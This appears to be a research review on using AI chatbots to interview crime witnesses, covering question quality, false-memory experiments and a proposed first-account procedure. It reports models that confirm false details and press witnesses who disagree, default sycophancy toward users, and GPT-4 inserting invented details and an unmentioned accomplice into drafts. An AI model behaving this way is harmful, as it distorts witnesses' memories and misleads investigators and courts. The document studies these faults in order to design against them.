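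Järvilehto and colleagues found that a model could write excellent single questions and still interview badly. In their conversation task, GPT-4 Turbo conducted 16 interviews in Japanese with animated child avatars, whose answers a program selected according to the type of question. Each avatar had nine correct details to give, but poor questions could make it give false ones. The researchers compared the results with earlier interviews by 32 students and 32 professionals (psychologists or police officers). Some of these interviewers had already practiced and received feedback on their questions.

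| Interviewer | Recommended questions | Other questions | Share recommended | Correct details | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.7 | 17.7 | 33% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Students before feedback | 8.1 | 8.8 | 44% | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Students after feedback | 9.8 | 5.9 | 59% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Professionals before feedback | 12.3 | 14.5 | 44% | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Professionals after feedback | 18.8 | 6.8 | 71% | 5.4 | 0.9 |

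*Averages per interview.*

The model's low number of wrong details is not evidence of good interviewing, because most of its interviews barely touched on the suspected abuse. When one avatar mentioned the cartoon cat Doraemon, the model asked how the child felt while watching it, then what sort of cats the child liked, then what was best about Doraemon. Järvilehto and colleagues attribute this to training. Developers train chatbots to respond helpfully to whatever the user brings up, but an interviewer has to keep the conversation on the subject.

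In the writing task, psychologists, lay people and two language models read 100 short interview excerpts in which suspected abuse had already come up, and wrote the next question for each. With the instructions written for people, GPT-4 wrote open invitations 10.2% of the time and yes-or-no questions 33.4% of the time, compared with 5.4% and 31.4% for the psychologists. After the researchers rewrote its instructions, with less explanation and more examples of good and bad questions, GPT-4's invitations rose to 67.8% and its yes-or-no questions fell to 3.7%. Llama 2, a model that an organisation can run on its own computers, also improved, but reached only 18% invitations.

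The comparison was uneven because nobody rewrote the instructions for the psychologists, who could not look back at them while working and had no special training in investigative interviews. GPT-4's questions also varied in type. When it responded to the same excerpt 30 times, typically about 72% of its questions were of the same type. An operator who wants every witness to hear the same opening question would therefore do better to store it than to have a model write it each time.

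### Newer models and adaptive follow-ups

Both studies used models from 2023. *The AI interviewer* (Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones in the autumn of 2025, including GPT-5 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A person first asked ten Russian speakers 54 fixed questions about life, work and values. Each model then read the answers one at a time and decided whether to ask a follow-up. Another model, playing the respondent, answered the follow-ups. Three psycholinguists judged 1,658 of the follow-ups without knowing which model had written them.

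More than 80% of every model's follow-ups counted as open, meaning they did not suggest an answer. The models differed much more in how persistently they questioned. GPT-5 Chat asked 19 follow-ups per interview, while Grok 4 asked 46, many of them after answers the experts considered complete.

This is a clear improvement on ChatGPT's one open question in 435, although the tasks and definitions differ too much for a direct comparison. The experts judged whether a question was leading, but nobody could check the answers against a known event. The experts also gave credit for using earlier information, which has risks. For example, Grok 4 brought up one respondent's high neuroticism score 24 times in a single interview.

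Tailored follow-ups may also add less than they seem to. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), 26 people answered both a model's adaptive follow-ups and four fixed ones. A model then predicted their decisions from the transcripts with 40.2% accuracy using the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% using the fixed ones. Predicting decisions differs from recovering a memory, and 26 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Still, an operator who can write good follow-ups in advance has little reason to assume improvised ones will work better.

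### Common faults

One fault is asking several questions in one turn. When a child avatar told GPT-4 that she liked the slide, the model asked what kind of play she did on it, whether she had a special way of playing alone, and whether she often played with someone else. If a child answers "yes", a reader of the transcript can't tell what she has agreed to. The problem got worse when Järvilehto and colleagues gave the model detailed guidelines and protocols, which made its questions long and complicated. A short list of rules worked better. Software can also check each draft before the witness sees it and reject any that contains more than one question.

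Models also probe too little or badly. When an avatar said "I don't know", GPT-4 sometimes replied that the child didn't have to talk and then changed the subject or let the interview end. Some newer systems instead keep asking the same question. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) had five AI interviewers question 450 people about weight management, Asian American identity or AI at work. In the interviews that participants rated worst, the most common failure was repetition. "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question," one participant complained. A witness may also take repetition as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

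LLMRoleplay gathered the most relevant material of the five systems. It asked for a concrete example when an answer lacked detail, and moved clearly to the next topic once it had covered one. All five ran on the same language model, so the differences came from the instructions and software around it, which an operator can change. For a witness interview, a sensible limit would be one reworded open prompt after the witness says "I don't know", though nobody appears to have tested that rule.

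The most dangerous fault is a false premise carried over from the case file. Before each avatar interview, the researchers gave GPT-4 a short case summary. One described Kohei, a 4-year-old who "one day" came home from seeing his father and said some worrying things. The model asked Kohei whether he had done "anything special or new" with his father "today". It took the father from the summary, not from anything Kohei had said, and added "today" itself. In the petrol station case, a model whose file contained another customer's mistaken report of a red getaway car might ask, "Where was the red car parked?"

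It is hard to say how often AI interviewers ask suggestive questions. Järvilehto and colleagues left these questions out of their analysis of the writing task because a classifier often can't recognise one without the wider context. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested a chatbot that asked misleading questions by design, so its results measure the harm such questions do, not how often a model would ask one by accident.

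Keeping the file away from the model removes the most obvious source of false premises. Software can also compare each draft question with the witness's answers and substitute a stored open prompt for any question that mentions a new person, object, place or time. That check would block a question that introduced the red car. Unless it also compared actions, it would miss "Why did he hit her?" when the witness had mentioned the man and the girl but no blow.

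## Responding to the answers

Checking only the questions leaves the interviewer's replies unchecked. Most interviewers comment on an answer before asking the next question, and a remark like "Good, that helps" lets the witness know how they are doing. Confirming feedback is any reply that tells a person their answer was right, useful or expected. Sycophantic language models tend to give it.

### Confirming feedback from people

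Most of the research concerns police lineups, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from a row of people or photographs. In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people an event and then a lineup that did not include the culprit, so everyone who picked somebody was wrong. The experimenter told some of them, "Good, you identified the suspect," and said nothing to others. Witnesses who heard the remark later recalled having been more confident when they chose. They also reported having had a better view of the culprit and paid closer attention to him, although the event was over before the experimenter spoke.

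Later experiments have confirmed this many times. *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006) pooled 20 tests with more than 2,400 witnesses, and *The Eyewitness Post-Identification Feedback Effect 15 Years Later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) covered 7,000 people in North America, Europe and Australia. Slides on this research from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, put the effect at 0.58 standard deviations for how good a view witnesses thought they had, and 0.48 for how much attention they thought they had paid. An effect of 0.58 means that the average witness who got the feedback would rate their view higher than about 72% of those who did not. Researchers now also use the effect as a tool. In *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, they used feedback to shift witnesses' confidence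 and check whether a new statistical model picked up the change.

Inflated confidence misleads people who have to judge the witness. Laura Smalarz and Gary Wells found in 2014 that people were worse at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones when the witnesses had received confirming feedback. The Oregon Supreme Court warned in 2012 that such feedback can "increase the appearance of reliability without increasing reliability itself".

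Feedback during an interview can affect what witnesses say next as well as how sure they feel, because they are still giving their account, whereas feedback in a lineup comes after they have chosen. In a 2001 experiment, Maria Zaragoza and colleagues pressed witnesses to make up answers about things they had not seen. Witnesses whose interviewer confirmed the invented answers formed more false memories of them and were more confident in those memories.

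Not all feedback has such effects. *Computer Mediated Social Comparative Feedback Does Not Affect Metacognitive Regulation* reports a 2017 experiment in which a computer gave people feedback on how they compared with others. The feedback did not change how they decided what to report from memory. The type of feedback may matter, since a general comparison with other people is different from being told that a particular answer was correct.

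### An AI police chatbot that confirmed false details

The main experiment on feedback from an AI interviewer is *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, which Samantha Chan and colleagues at MIT carried out with Elizabeth Loftus. They recruited 200 people online, showed them silent security-camera footage of an armed robbery in a shop, and had them play Pac-Man for two and a half minutes. The researchers then randomly divided the participants into four groups of 50.

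The control group had no interview. A second group filled in an online survey of 25 yes-or-no questions. A third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which the researchers introduced as an AI police interviewer. It moved on to the next question whatever the person answered. The fourth group answered the same questions from another supposed police chatbot, which used GPT-4 to comment on their answers.

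Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", when the robbers had walked. The false details in the other four were a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo.

The researchers instructed GPT-4 to confirm the false answers to these five questions with phrases such as "in line with the evidence". When one participant agreed that there had been a camera, the chatbot said this was correct and repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car. It added that the camera had probably filmed the car and perhaps the robbers' faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

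The chatbot also pushed back when people rejected a false detail. When one participant wrote that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo, it answered that this did not match the records, that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and that only a small percentage of people had noticed it. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

After another short break, everyone answered questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Chan and colleagues counted any answer on the "yes" side as a false memory, so their figures do not separate remembering from believing or guessing. A week later, 194 of the 200 people answered the same questions again.

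| Group | Soon after the interview | A week later | Excess over control, soon after | Excess over control, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interview (control) | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) | | |
| Survey | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

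*Average number of false memories per person, out of five.*

The generative chatbot's effect was 25.6 percentage points compared with the control group. The misleading questions alone, asked in a plain survey, accounted for 10.8 of those points. Asking them through a scripted chatbot added 5.2, which could be due to chance, and commenting on the answers added the remaining 9.6.

Those 9.6 points are the best available estimate of the harm that an AI interviewer's feedback can do, because the two chatbots asked the same questions. Loftus was not surprised by the effect. "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them," she said in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*. But the replies confirmed the false detail, repeated it, often added to it and sometimes praised the witness, so operators can't tell from the experiment which of these did the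 most damage.

A week later, people who had talked to the generative chatbot reported as many false memories as before, but the control group reported more, so the gap between them had shrunk to 16.4 points. Chan and colleagues suggest that people in the control group had begun to confuse the film with things they had encountered or imagined since. The first questionnaire may have contributed, because it asked everyone about a car, a knife and a tattoo. If so, even a memory test can introduce false details, and an investigator who asks a witness the same closed questions twice risks doing the same.

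After a week, the generative chatbot's figure was still 8.4 points higher than the scripted one's, but with fewer than 50 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance. The only clear difference at that point was between the generative chatbot and no interview.

### Reading the robbery results

Chan and colleagues deliberately made one in five questions misleading. A well-designed system would ask far fewer misleading questions, but a system working from a case file that contains an error might ask several about the same false detail.

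The researchers told GPT-4 to confirm certain false answers and contradict people who disagreed, so its replies were not its default behaviour. They attribute part of the effect to sycophancy, but a sycophantic model would probably have agreed with the person who doubted the tattoo. The chatbot acted more like a detective with a fixed theory, who rewards answers that fit it and questions those that don't. This fault differs from sycophancy, but it is a real danger if an operator gives an AI interviewer the police version of events.

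The 36.4% figure is also easy to misread. It is the average of 1.82 false memories divided by the five false details, so it is a share of details, not of people. The MIT Media Lab correctly describes it as a share of responses, but the paper itself says in places that 36.4% of users were misled. In the Bloomberg column *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it*, Flam wrote that about a third of the people who got misleading questions later recalled the robbers arriving by car. The average can't support either statement, because most participants might have accepted one or two false details each, or a minority might have accepted nearly all of them.

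The findings on confidence are weaker than they look. Chan and colleagues report that people's confidence in their false memories was about twice as high with the generative chatbot as in the control group, at 1.02 compared with 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3. They calculated confidence by subtracting 4 from the answer on the seven-point scale, so a hesitant "yes" scored 1 and a definite one scored 3, and did not ask about it separately. Every false memory therefore scored at least 1, but three of the four groups averaged below 1, so the averages must include zeros from cases where there was no false memory. On this measure, a group with more false memories would appear more confident even if nobody in it felt any surer. The lineup experiments are better evidence of confidence because they ask witnesses directly how confident they were.

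The experiment's results are little help in predicting who is at risk. Age, gender and education, which the researchers had expected to matter, made no significant difference. People who had used chatbots less were more easily misled, but so were people who knew more about AI in general or had a strong interest in crime. Chan and colleagues suggest that general knowledge of AI may not make people wary of chatbots. The analysis covered 17 traits in 200 participants, so some of these links may be due to chance.

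### False details in an ordinary conversation

An interviewer can also introduce a false detail in a passing comment, without asking about it. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 180 people, who each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. One group then did nothing further, two groups read an AI-written summary (one honest, one misleading), and two discussed the article with a chatbot (one honest, one misleading).

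*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study with five groups of 36 people and a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Participants answered 15 questions about whether particular points, ten real and five false, had appeared in an article they had read. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and remembered the fewest real points. They were also less confident about the real points than people in the honest groups were.

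*Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an unsigned summary of the work, reports that people who used the misleading chatbot had 2.92 times as many false memories as those who only read the article. The misleading written summary did much less harm. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance.

A reply quoted in the unsigned summary shows how this can happen. The chatbot responded to a participant's mention of regulation by saying there were rumours that government security grants for small shops were a cover for surveillance. It then asked what the participant thought about the balance between security and privacy. That question was open and suggested no answer, so a check of the question alone would have missed the false detail in the sentence before it. Software that screens an AI interviewer's output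 therefore has to check the whole turn.

The experiment differed substantially from a witness interview. Participants were recalling an article that mattered little to them, they answered questions about it the same day, and the researchers had set the chatbot up to mislead them. Still, the comparison with the written summary suggests that misinformation does more harm in a conversation than on a page, possibly because people had to respond to the false statement in the chat but could skim past it in the summary.

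### How often models agree with people

Both chatbots misled people because researchers had told them to. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, side with people by default. Its researchers gave the models about 3,000 requests for personal advice and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum's readers had decided that they were.

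The models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. According to Stanford University (2026), the figure covers both the advice requests and the Reddit posts. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap of 48 points. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases and the human verdict never did. The average of these two gaps is close to 49 points. A 49% relative increase would be a much smaller gap, with the models endorsing only about 58% of the actions in the advice requests.

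All 11 models were well above the human rate. The technology news site The Decoder reports gaps ranging from 38 points for Mistral-7B to 55 points for a Llama model. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how this agreement affects those who receive it. In the experiment most like an interview, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. Those whose model took their side were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imaginary conflict.

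People also trusted the agreeable model more and were more inclined to use it again. In a 2025 preprint of the same research, Cheng and colleagues report that people rated its replies 9% higher for quality. An operator who chose between two AI interviewers by asking witnesses which they preferred might therefore pick the more harmful one.

Giving replies a neutral, machine-like tone instead of a warm one did not reduce their influence, and it made no difference whether people thought the replies came from an AI or a person. The effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective. A witness may well see a police computer that way, so a notice saying "You are talking to an AI" should not count as protection against sycophancy.

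None of these experiments measured memory. A person can become surer that they were right in a quarrel and still remember accurately who said what. The recall finding from Milne and May would fill this gap, because they compare AI that validates and elaborates an account with AI that only receives it, which is the comparison an operator needs. But no paper on the experiment appears to be public, and the forthcoming paper they mention instead classifies the errors that language models make in police work. Until the data are published, their finding is only a reason for caution.

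### Evidence from other experiments

The robbery experiment used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with a newer model. Using a current model with the same instructions would probably reveal little, since newer models are better at following instructions and would confirm the false answers just as readily. It would be more useful to tell the model only to interview the witness, then count how often it confirms a wrong answer without being told to.

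The closest study so far is *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment in which 28 people watched a 36-second security video of an apparent robbery in a convenience store, waited 15 minutes, and then wrote a witness statement with GPT-4's help. Thirteen people used the standard model. For the other 15, the researchers had instructed it to follow an official guide to questioning eyewitnesses. If a witness mentioned a vehicle, for example, the model was supposed to ask what colour the vehicle was and avoid questions like "Was the vehicle red?"

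An hour later, everyone answered 50 questions about the video with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The two groups did equally well, averaging 24.23 correct answers with the ordinary model and 24.20 with the guided one. This doesn't show that the default behaviour is harmless, because no group wrote a statement without AI. Both versions might have helped, harmed or made no difference. The model was also mainly a writing assistant, and some people handed in a statement that it had written for them.

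There were signs that people who had used the ordinary model judged the intruder more harshly. They scored his conduct 8.15 on average, compared with 10.00 in the guided group, where higher scores were more favourable. In the guided group, people who felt they understood the event clearly tended to remember it better, whereas in the other group they tended to trust the model's output more. Zhou and colleagues made several such comparisons with very few people, so chance could account for some of these results. If they hold up, the guide's main benefit would be to make witnesses' confidence a better indicator of their accuracy. Confirming feedback in lineups weakens that link between confidence and accuracy.

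### Replies that keep a witness talking

A neutral reply shows the witness that the interviewer has heard the answer, but gives no opinion on it and adds no facts. The examples below return to the customer who saw a man shout at the girl on the till in a petrol station.

| What the witness has just said | Neutral reply | Contaminating reply | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car was maybe blue | "You said the car was maybe blue. Tell me more about the car." | "Thank you, the blue car is a very helpful detail." | It drops the "maybe" and rewards a guess |
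| The man had something in his hand | "Tell me more about what was in his hand." | "So he was armed. That must have been terrifying." | It adds a weapon and a feeling |
| There was no one else in the shop | "Okay. What happened next?" | "That doesn't match what other people have told us." | It presses the witness to change the answer |
| They don't remember his face | "That's fine. Tell me about anything else you noticed." | "Take your time. Most people remember his face." | It makes not knowing seem like a failure |
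| They were frightened | "I'm sorry. We can stop for a while if you'd like." | "Anyone would be, with a violent man like that." | It describes the man for the witness |
| They want to know whether they got the time right | "I can't say whether an answer is right. I'd like to know what you remember." | "Yes, that fits with the camera footage." | It confirms the answer from another source |

Nobody appears to have tested these particular replies on witnesses. The replies are based on the experiments on feedback, and the robbery experiment gives them some indirect support. In that experiment, the scripted chatbot asked the same misleading questions as the generative one but made no comment on any answer, and it misled people less.

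Even neutral wording can influence a witness if the interviewer uses it selectively. If it says "Okay" after most answers but "Thank you, that's clear" whenever an answer agrees with the case file, the witness may be able to work out within a few minutes which answers the police want. The interviewer can give the same hint through its follow-up questions, for example by asking four about the man's jacket and none about his shoes. The safest approach is to acknowledge every answer in much the same way and to ask for more about each person and object in the order the witness mentioned them.

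When the interviewer refers back to an answer, it should use the witness's own words, including any "maybe" or "I think". Paraphrasing is risky because a model can easily turn "a sort of dark coat" into "the black coat", and a tired witness may not correct it. If the interviewer needs to summarize, it is better to do so at the end and ask the witness to correct the summary.

An interviewer can be neutral and still be warm. A witness who gets nothing but "Okay" may feel that nobody is listening and give up early. The interviewer can be kind about the person's distress, thank them for their time and offer a break, as long as it says nothing about whether the answers are good. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people's judgement was affected by whether the reply took their side, but a warm tone made no significant difference. This suggests that an operator can keep the warmth and remove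 the agreement. Those conversations were about quarrels, though, so this needs testing with witnesses.

The simplest way to keep an AI interviewer's replies neutral is to stop the model from writing them. An operator can store a dozen approved acknowledgements and have the software attach one to each question. This makes the conversation a little stiff, but it prevents the model from writing "Excellent observation" to a witness who is guessing. If the model writes its own replies, a separate check should reject any that praise an answer, call it correct or compare it with other evidence.

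The operator should also turn off any feature that carries notes from one conversation into the next. These features store snippets of what a person said, and can keep a mistake while losing the correction that followed it. Models have also been much more sycophantic with these features on. If a witness said "a red car, no, wait, it was a van" on Monday, the interviewer could agree with them about the red car on Thursday.

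Interviewers should ask how sure the witness is right after the witness describes something important, before anyone reacts to it. A court can then compare that answer with the witness's confidence at trial. If the interviewer gives a contaminating reply, it should correct itself at once, for example by saying that it has no information about a weapon. Because a correction may not fully undo the reply's effect, the record should also mark the reply, so that nobody later mistakes the witness's talk of a weapon for an independent memory.

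## Taking a witness's first account

The case for using an AI interviewer is strongest for the first account, which police may otherwise not take for days or weeks. A first account is short, and most witnesses can answer much the same questions, so taking one requires less judgement than a full interview. To be useful here, a chatbot has to leave the witness remembering more than they would have without it, and it must not add anything of its own to their memory, but it doesn't have to match a skilled interviewer.

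### Why an early account helps

People forget quickly at first and then more slowly. *Protecting Eyewitness Evidence* (Gabbert, Hope and Fisher, 2009) cites an experiment in which people who waited three weeks recalled about 43% fewer details of a simulated crime than people questioned immediately. People forget fine details first, so a witness may remember a jacket long after forgetting its colour.

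Recalling something makes it easier to recall again, an effect known as retrieval practice. One explanation is that each attempt strengthens the details and the links between them, so that remembering one detail later brings back others. Students who took a test straight after a lecture, for example, remembered more of it a month later.

Recalling an event can also strengthen mistakes. Witnesses tend to repeat errors from their first account in later ones, and recalling only part of an event can make the rest harder to remember. Gabbert and colleagues therefore worried that the few hurried questions police often ask at the scene might do more harm than good.

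### The Self-Administered Interview

The Self-Administered Interview is a booklet that a witness fills in alone. Its instructions include two from the cognitive interview, to think back to the scene and to report everything, and one not to guess. The witness then describes the people involved, sketches the scene, and answers questions about details that witnesses often leave out, such as the lighting and who else was there.

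In the first experiment, 55 people watched a film of an attempted car break-in. Those who used the booklet reported an average of 70.7 correct details, compared with 41.5 for people told only to write down all they could. Those questioned by a trained interviewer, who used most of the cognitive interview, reported 84.5. Accuracy, the share of reported details that were correct, was 89% with the booklet, 91% with the simple request and 93% with the interviewer.

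The second experiment tested memory after a delay. Half of the 42 participants spent about 30 minutes completing the booklet straight after the film. A week later, this group recalled an average of 62 correct details with 93% accuracy, while the others recalled 45.9 with 88% accuracy.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) combined 19 studies of the booklet. In their first accounts, people who completed it reported about 23 more correct details and three more wrong ones than comparison groups, which mainly gave a simple written account. In later accounts, they gave about 11 more correct details than people who had not completed it, and their accuracy was about three percentage points higher. The benefit varied a lot between studies. Gabbert and Hope, who helped develop the booklet, also co-wrote the review, although police can use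 the booklet free of charge.

In the review's three comparisons with another structured set of questions, the booklet had no clear advantage in correct details, so most of its benefit may come from the structure. In all the studies, people completed the booklet within an hour of the event. Other research suggests that it works less well after a day or more, so a chatbot version that sends its first message the next morning may miss much of the benefit.

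An early account does not reliably protect a witness from misinformation. In *The effect of response modality on witness statements* (Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 93 Portuguese students watched a mock crime and then completed an interview aloud, by typing, or not at all. Four days later, everyone read a news report containing false details. After another three days, both interview groups gave fuller accounts than the group without one, but they were just as likely to accept the false details. Earlier experiments had disagreed on this point. An early account is still valuable because investigators can see what the witness said before encountering the misinformation.

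### The ChatCharlie experiment

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, publishes guidance on taking a quick initial account at or near the scene. For *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (2025), Dando and Adam built ChatCharlie, a chatbot that follows this guidance. They showed 90 adults a one-minute film of two people robbing a corner shop. Within ten minutes, 30 typed a first account to ChatCharlie and 30 gave one to a person face to face. The other 30 gave none. A week later, one interviewer questioned all 90 in person, following a script.

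The chatbot and the human interviewers did about equally well at the first stage. On average, people gave ChatCharlie 37.0 correct details and 3.9 errors, and the human interviewers 39.5 correct details and 4.7 errors. The table shows the results a week later. An error is a real detail that someone described wrongly, such as a brown jacket remembered as black, and a confabulation is something that was not in the film.

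| First account | Correct details | Errors | Confabulations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To ChatCharlie | 56.67 | 6.57 | 0.87 | 88.9% |
| To a person | 52.47 | 4.40 | 1.63 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.17 | 5.97 | 0.73 | 85.2% |

*Averages per person in the interview a week after the film.*

People who had used ChatCharlie correctly recalled about 51% of the 111 details on the scoring list, compared with 34% for people who had given no first account. They also recalled more than people who had talked to a human, but that difference could be due to chance.

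The chatbot group also made the most errors. Differences as large as those between the three groups would arise about 2.6% of the time if the first account had no effect on errors. Many researchers would call that significant, but Dando and Adam do not, perhaps because they set a stricter threshold to allow for testing several outcomes. When the interviewer moved from free recall to specific questions, people who had first talked to a human made clearly fewer errors than either of the other groups. This gives police forces some reason to prefer an officer when one is available.

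Dando and Adam report contradictory results for confabulations. Their text says that both groups that gave a first account confabulated less than the group that did not. In their table, the group that gave no first account confabulated least, and the group that had talked to a person confabulated about twice as much as either of the others. The table is probably right, because recalculating the comparisons from its figures gives almost the same probabilities as those in the text, but for different pairs of groups. If so, ChatCharlie made no detectable difference to confabulation.

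Some of the accuracy figures also look unreliable. The in-person group scored 86% in free recall and 71% on specific questions, but 89.9% overall, when an overall score would normally fall between the two. The overall figures match the counts in the table, so they are safer to use.

People who had talked to a human were more confident in their first accounts, at 3.47 on a five-point scale compared with 2.80 for the chatbot group. A week later their confidence had dropped, while the chatbot group's had hardly changed. Confidence didn't predict accuracy in either group. But each person gave one rating for everything they had recalled, so asking how sure a witness is about a particular detail may still be useful.

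### Fixed questions or a language model

ChatCharlie almost certainly used fixed questions. Dando and Adam don't say so explicitly, but they describe a program that collects typed answers to a series of questions. They chose the task because the police guidance is so prescriptive, and they suggest that a future "AI version" might build rapport with witnesses.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for using a chat window to ask a witness carefully written questions within minutes of the event. It doesn't show what happens when a language model chooses the questions or comments on the answers. The chat window may also be no better than a paper form, since no group used one. According to *Examining the efficacy of a digital version of the Self-Administered Interview* (2021), moving the booklet to a website or phone is unlikely to make witnesses' reports worse.

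The film was also short and harmless, nobody tried to mislead the witnesses during the week, and the experiment didn't include a lineup. Describing a face can sometimes make it harder to recognise later, so these results don't show that a chatbot is safe for a witness who may have to identify a stranger.

Adam's doctoral thesis on the same project, *Chatbots and the Initial Account Interview for Gathering Eyewitness Information* (2025), suggests that typing did not hold older people back. In one experiment, participants aged 55 and over typed more correct details than younger ones, despite being less confident with technology. People who had used ChatCharlie also found it easier to admit gaps in their memory at the later interview. Their main worries were privacy and security.

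*Protecting Victim and Witness Statement* (Minhas, Elphick and Shaw, 2021) tested an earlier chatbot that followed a mostly fixed sequence based on the cognitive interview, but could pick out words in an answer and ask about them. After watching a film of workplace harassment, 127 people each used this program, a simpler chatbot, a questionnaire or a single open question. The program with follow-ups drew out the most accurate information. A technology company paid for the work, and the test came soon after the film, so it did not measure later memory. The researchers also excluded 33 people who misunderstood the task or wrote only one sentence in answer to the first question, but police can't exclude real witnesses who do the same.

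### Writing a statement with GPT-4

With a general-purpose language model, the witness can also ask the questions. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 28 people wrote a robbery statement with GPT-4, and giving the model an eyewitness protocol made no difference to memory scores. The participants' chats and interviews show the risks more clearly.

Some people used the ordinary model for advice on how to remember. One asked for tips, received a list of things to think about, such as the setting and the time, and then wrote the account alone. This resembles the Self-Administered Interview and gives the model little chance to suggest facts. Other people wanted to know what they might have missed. One of them described the robbery and was then asked, "Was there an accomplice acting as a lookout for the intruder?" The participant found such questions helpful, but this one introduced a person the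 participant had not mentioned.

The ordinary model also added details to the statements it drafted. The film had no sound, so when GPT-4 wrote about a voice, the participant noticed and had it changed. People were much less sure about plausible additions, such as the colour of someone's clothes or the number of people present, and tended to blame their own memory. One participant left in details that might have been added because they didn't know how to correct them. Asking witnesses to check a machine-written draft is therefore a weak safeguard for the details they remember least well.

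An assistant can also mislead people by not commenting on their answers. One participant assumed they were right because the assistant had encouraged them to talk and never told them they were wrong. A witness needs to hear at the start that the software has no information about what happened.

The equal memory scores are not very reassuring, because the study had so few people and no group working without AI. Zhou and colleagues also tested memory only an hour after the writing task, whereas the benefit of ChatCharlie appeared after a week.

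### What the software is allowed to say

In all of these experiments, people mostly typed to a machine. The systems differed far more in what they could say back. The results seem to conflict, and the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues, in which a police chatbot confirmed false details, points to serious harm.

| System | What it could say | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatCharlie | Fixed questions | More correct details a week later than with no first account |
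| Minhas and colleagues' chatbot | A script, plus follow-ups on the witness's own words | More accurate information than three simpler tools, soon after the film |
| GPT-4 with a protocol | Its own questions, within written rules | Same memory score as ordinary GPT-4 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | Anything, including suggestions and whole drafts | Same score, with some invented details in drafts |
| Chan and colleagues' generative chatbot | Misleading questions, plus comments confirming false answers | More false memories than with no interview |

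The results can't be ranked against each other because the researchers measured different things at different times. They suggest that a chat can help a witness as long as the software supplies no facts about the event. A fixed script does not guarantee this, because it can contain misleading questions, as the script for Chan and colleagues' chatbot did. None of these experiments compared witnesses interviewed by a language model under strict, honest instructions with witnesses who gave no first account. Until someone does that and tests memory after a delay, an operator should fix as much of the wording as possible.

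### A procedure for the first account

The steps below combine the parts of these methods with the best support. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

1. Start as soon as the witness is safe, within the hour if possible. Keep witnesses apart and have each use a separate device.
2. Offer a person before the first question. In research on police live chat, SIPR's *INTERACT Briefing 2 public views on live chat* (2024) reports that people judged both the process and the outcome to be fairer with a human operator.
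3. Check that the witness is an adult, is uninjured and sober, and can use the language of the interview comfortably.
4. Explain who will read the account and how the police will store it. Tell the witness that the software doesn't know what happened, that "I don't know" is a good answer, and that they should not guess.
5. Ask for the whole event in one stored, open request. Let the witness speak or type, and don't interrupt or set a time limit. In the Portuguese study, speaking was quicker than typing and just as accurate.
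6. Ask about each person, object and action the witness has mentioned, in their words and one question at a time. If a model chooses what to ask about, have it fill a gap in a stored sentence such as "Tell me more about ...".
7. Invite a sketch of the scene. Then ask the same few general questions of everyone, for example about the light, their view and who else was present.
8. Ask how sure the witness is about the most important details. Then ask whether they have talked to anyone or seen anything about the event since, and which parts of the account came from there.
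9. Ask once whether there is anything else, and provide a button that ends the interview at any point. Zhou and colleagues told their model to stop when a witness typed one exact sentence, which a tired person may never do.
10. Show the witness their own words to correct, keeping the original as well. Don't let the model write a statement. Ask the witness not to discuss the event or read about it before the full interview.
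11. Give the investigator the complete record, including the times and every question.

Some witnesses should give their first account to a person rather than an AI system. Gabbert and colleagues say that victims of violent or sexual crime, traumatised witnesses and other vulnerable people should have human support when they recount what happened. Children also need a trained interviewer. *Preserving the Past*, a study of children with intellectual disabilities, reports that early interviews may help to preserve children's memories, but that the findings are inconsistent.

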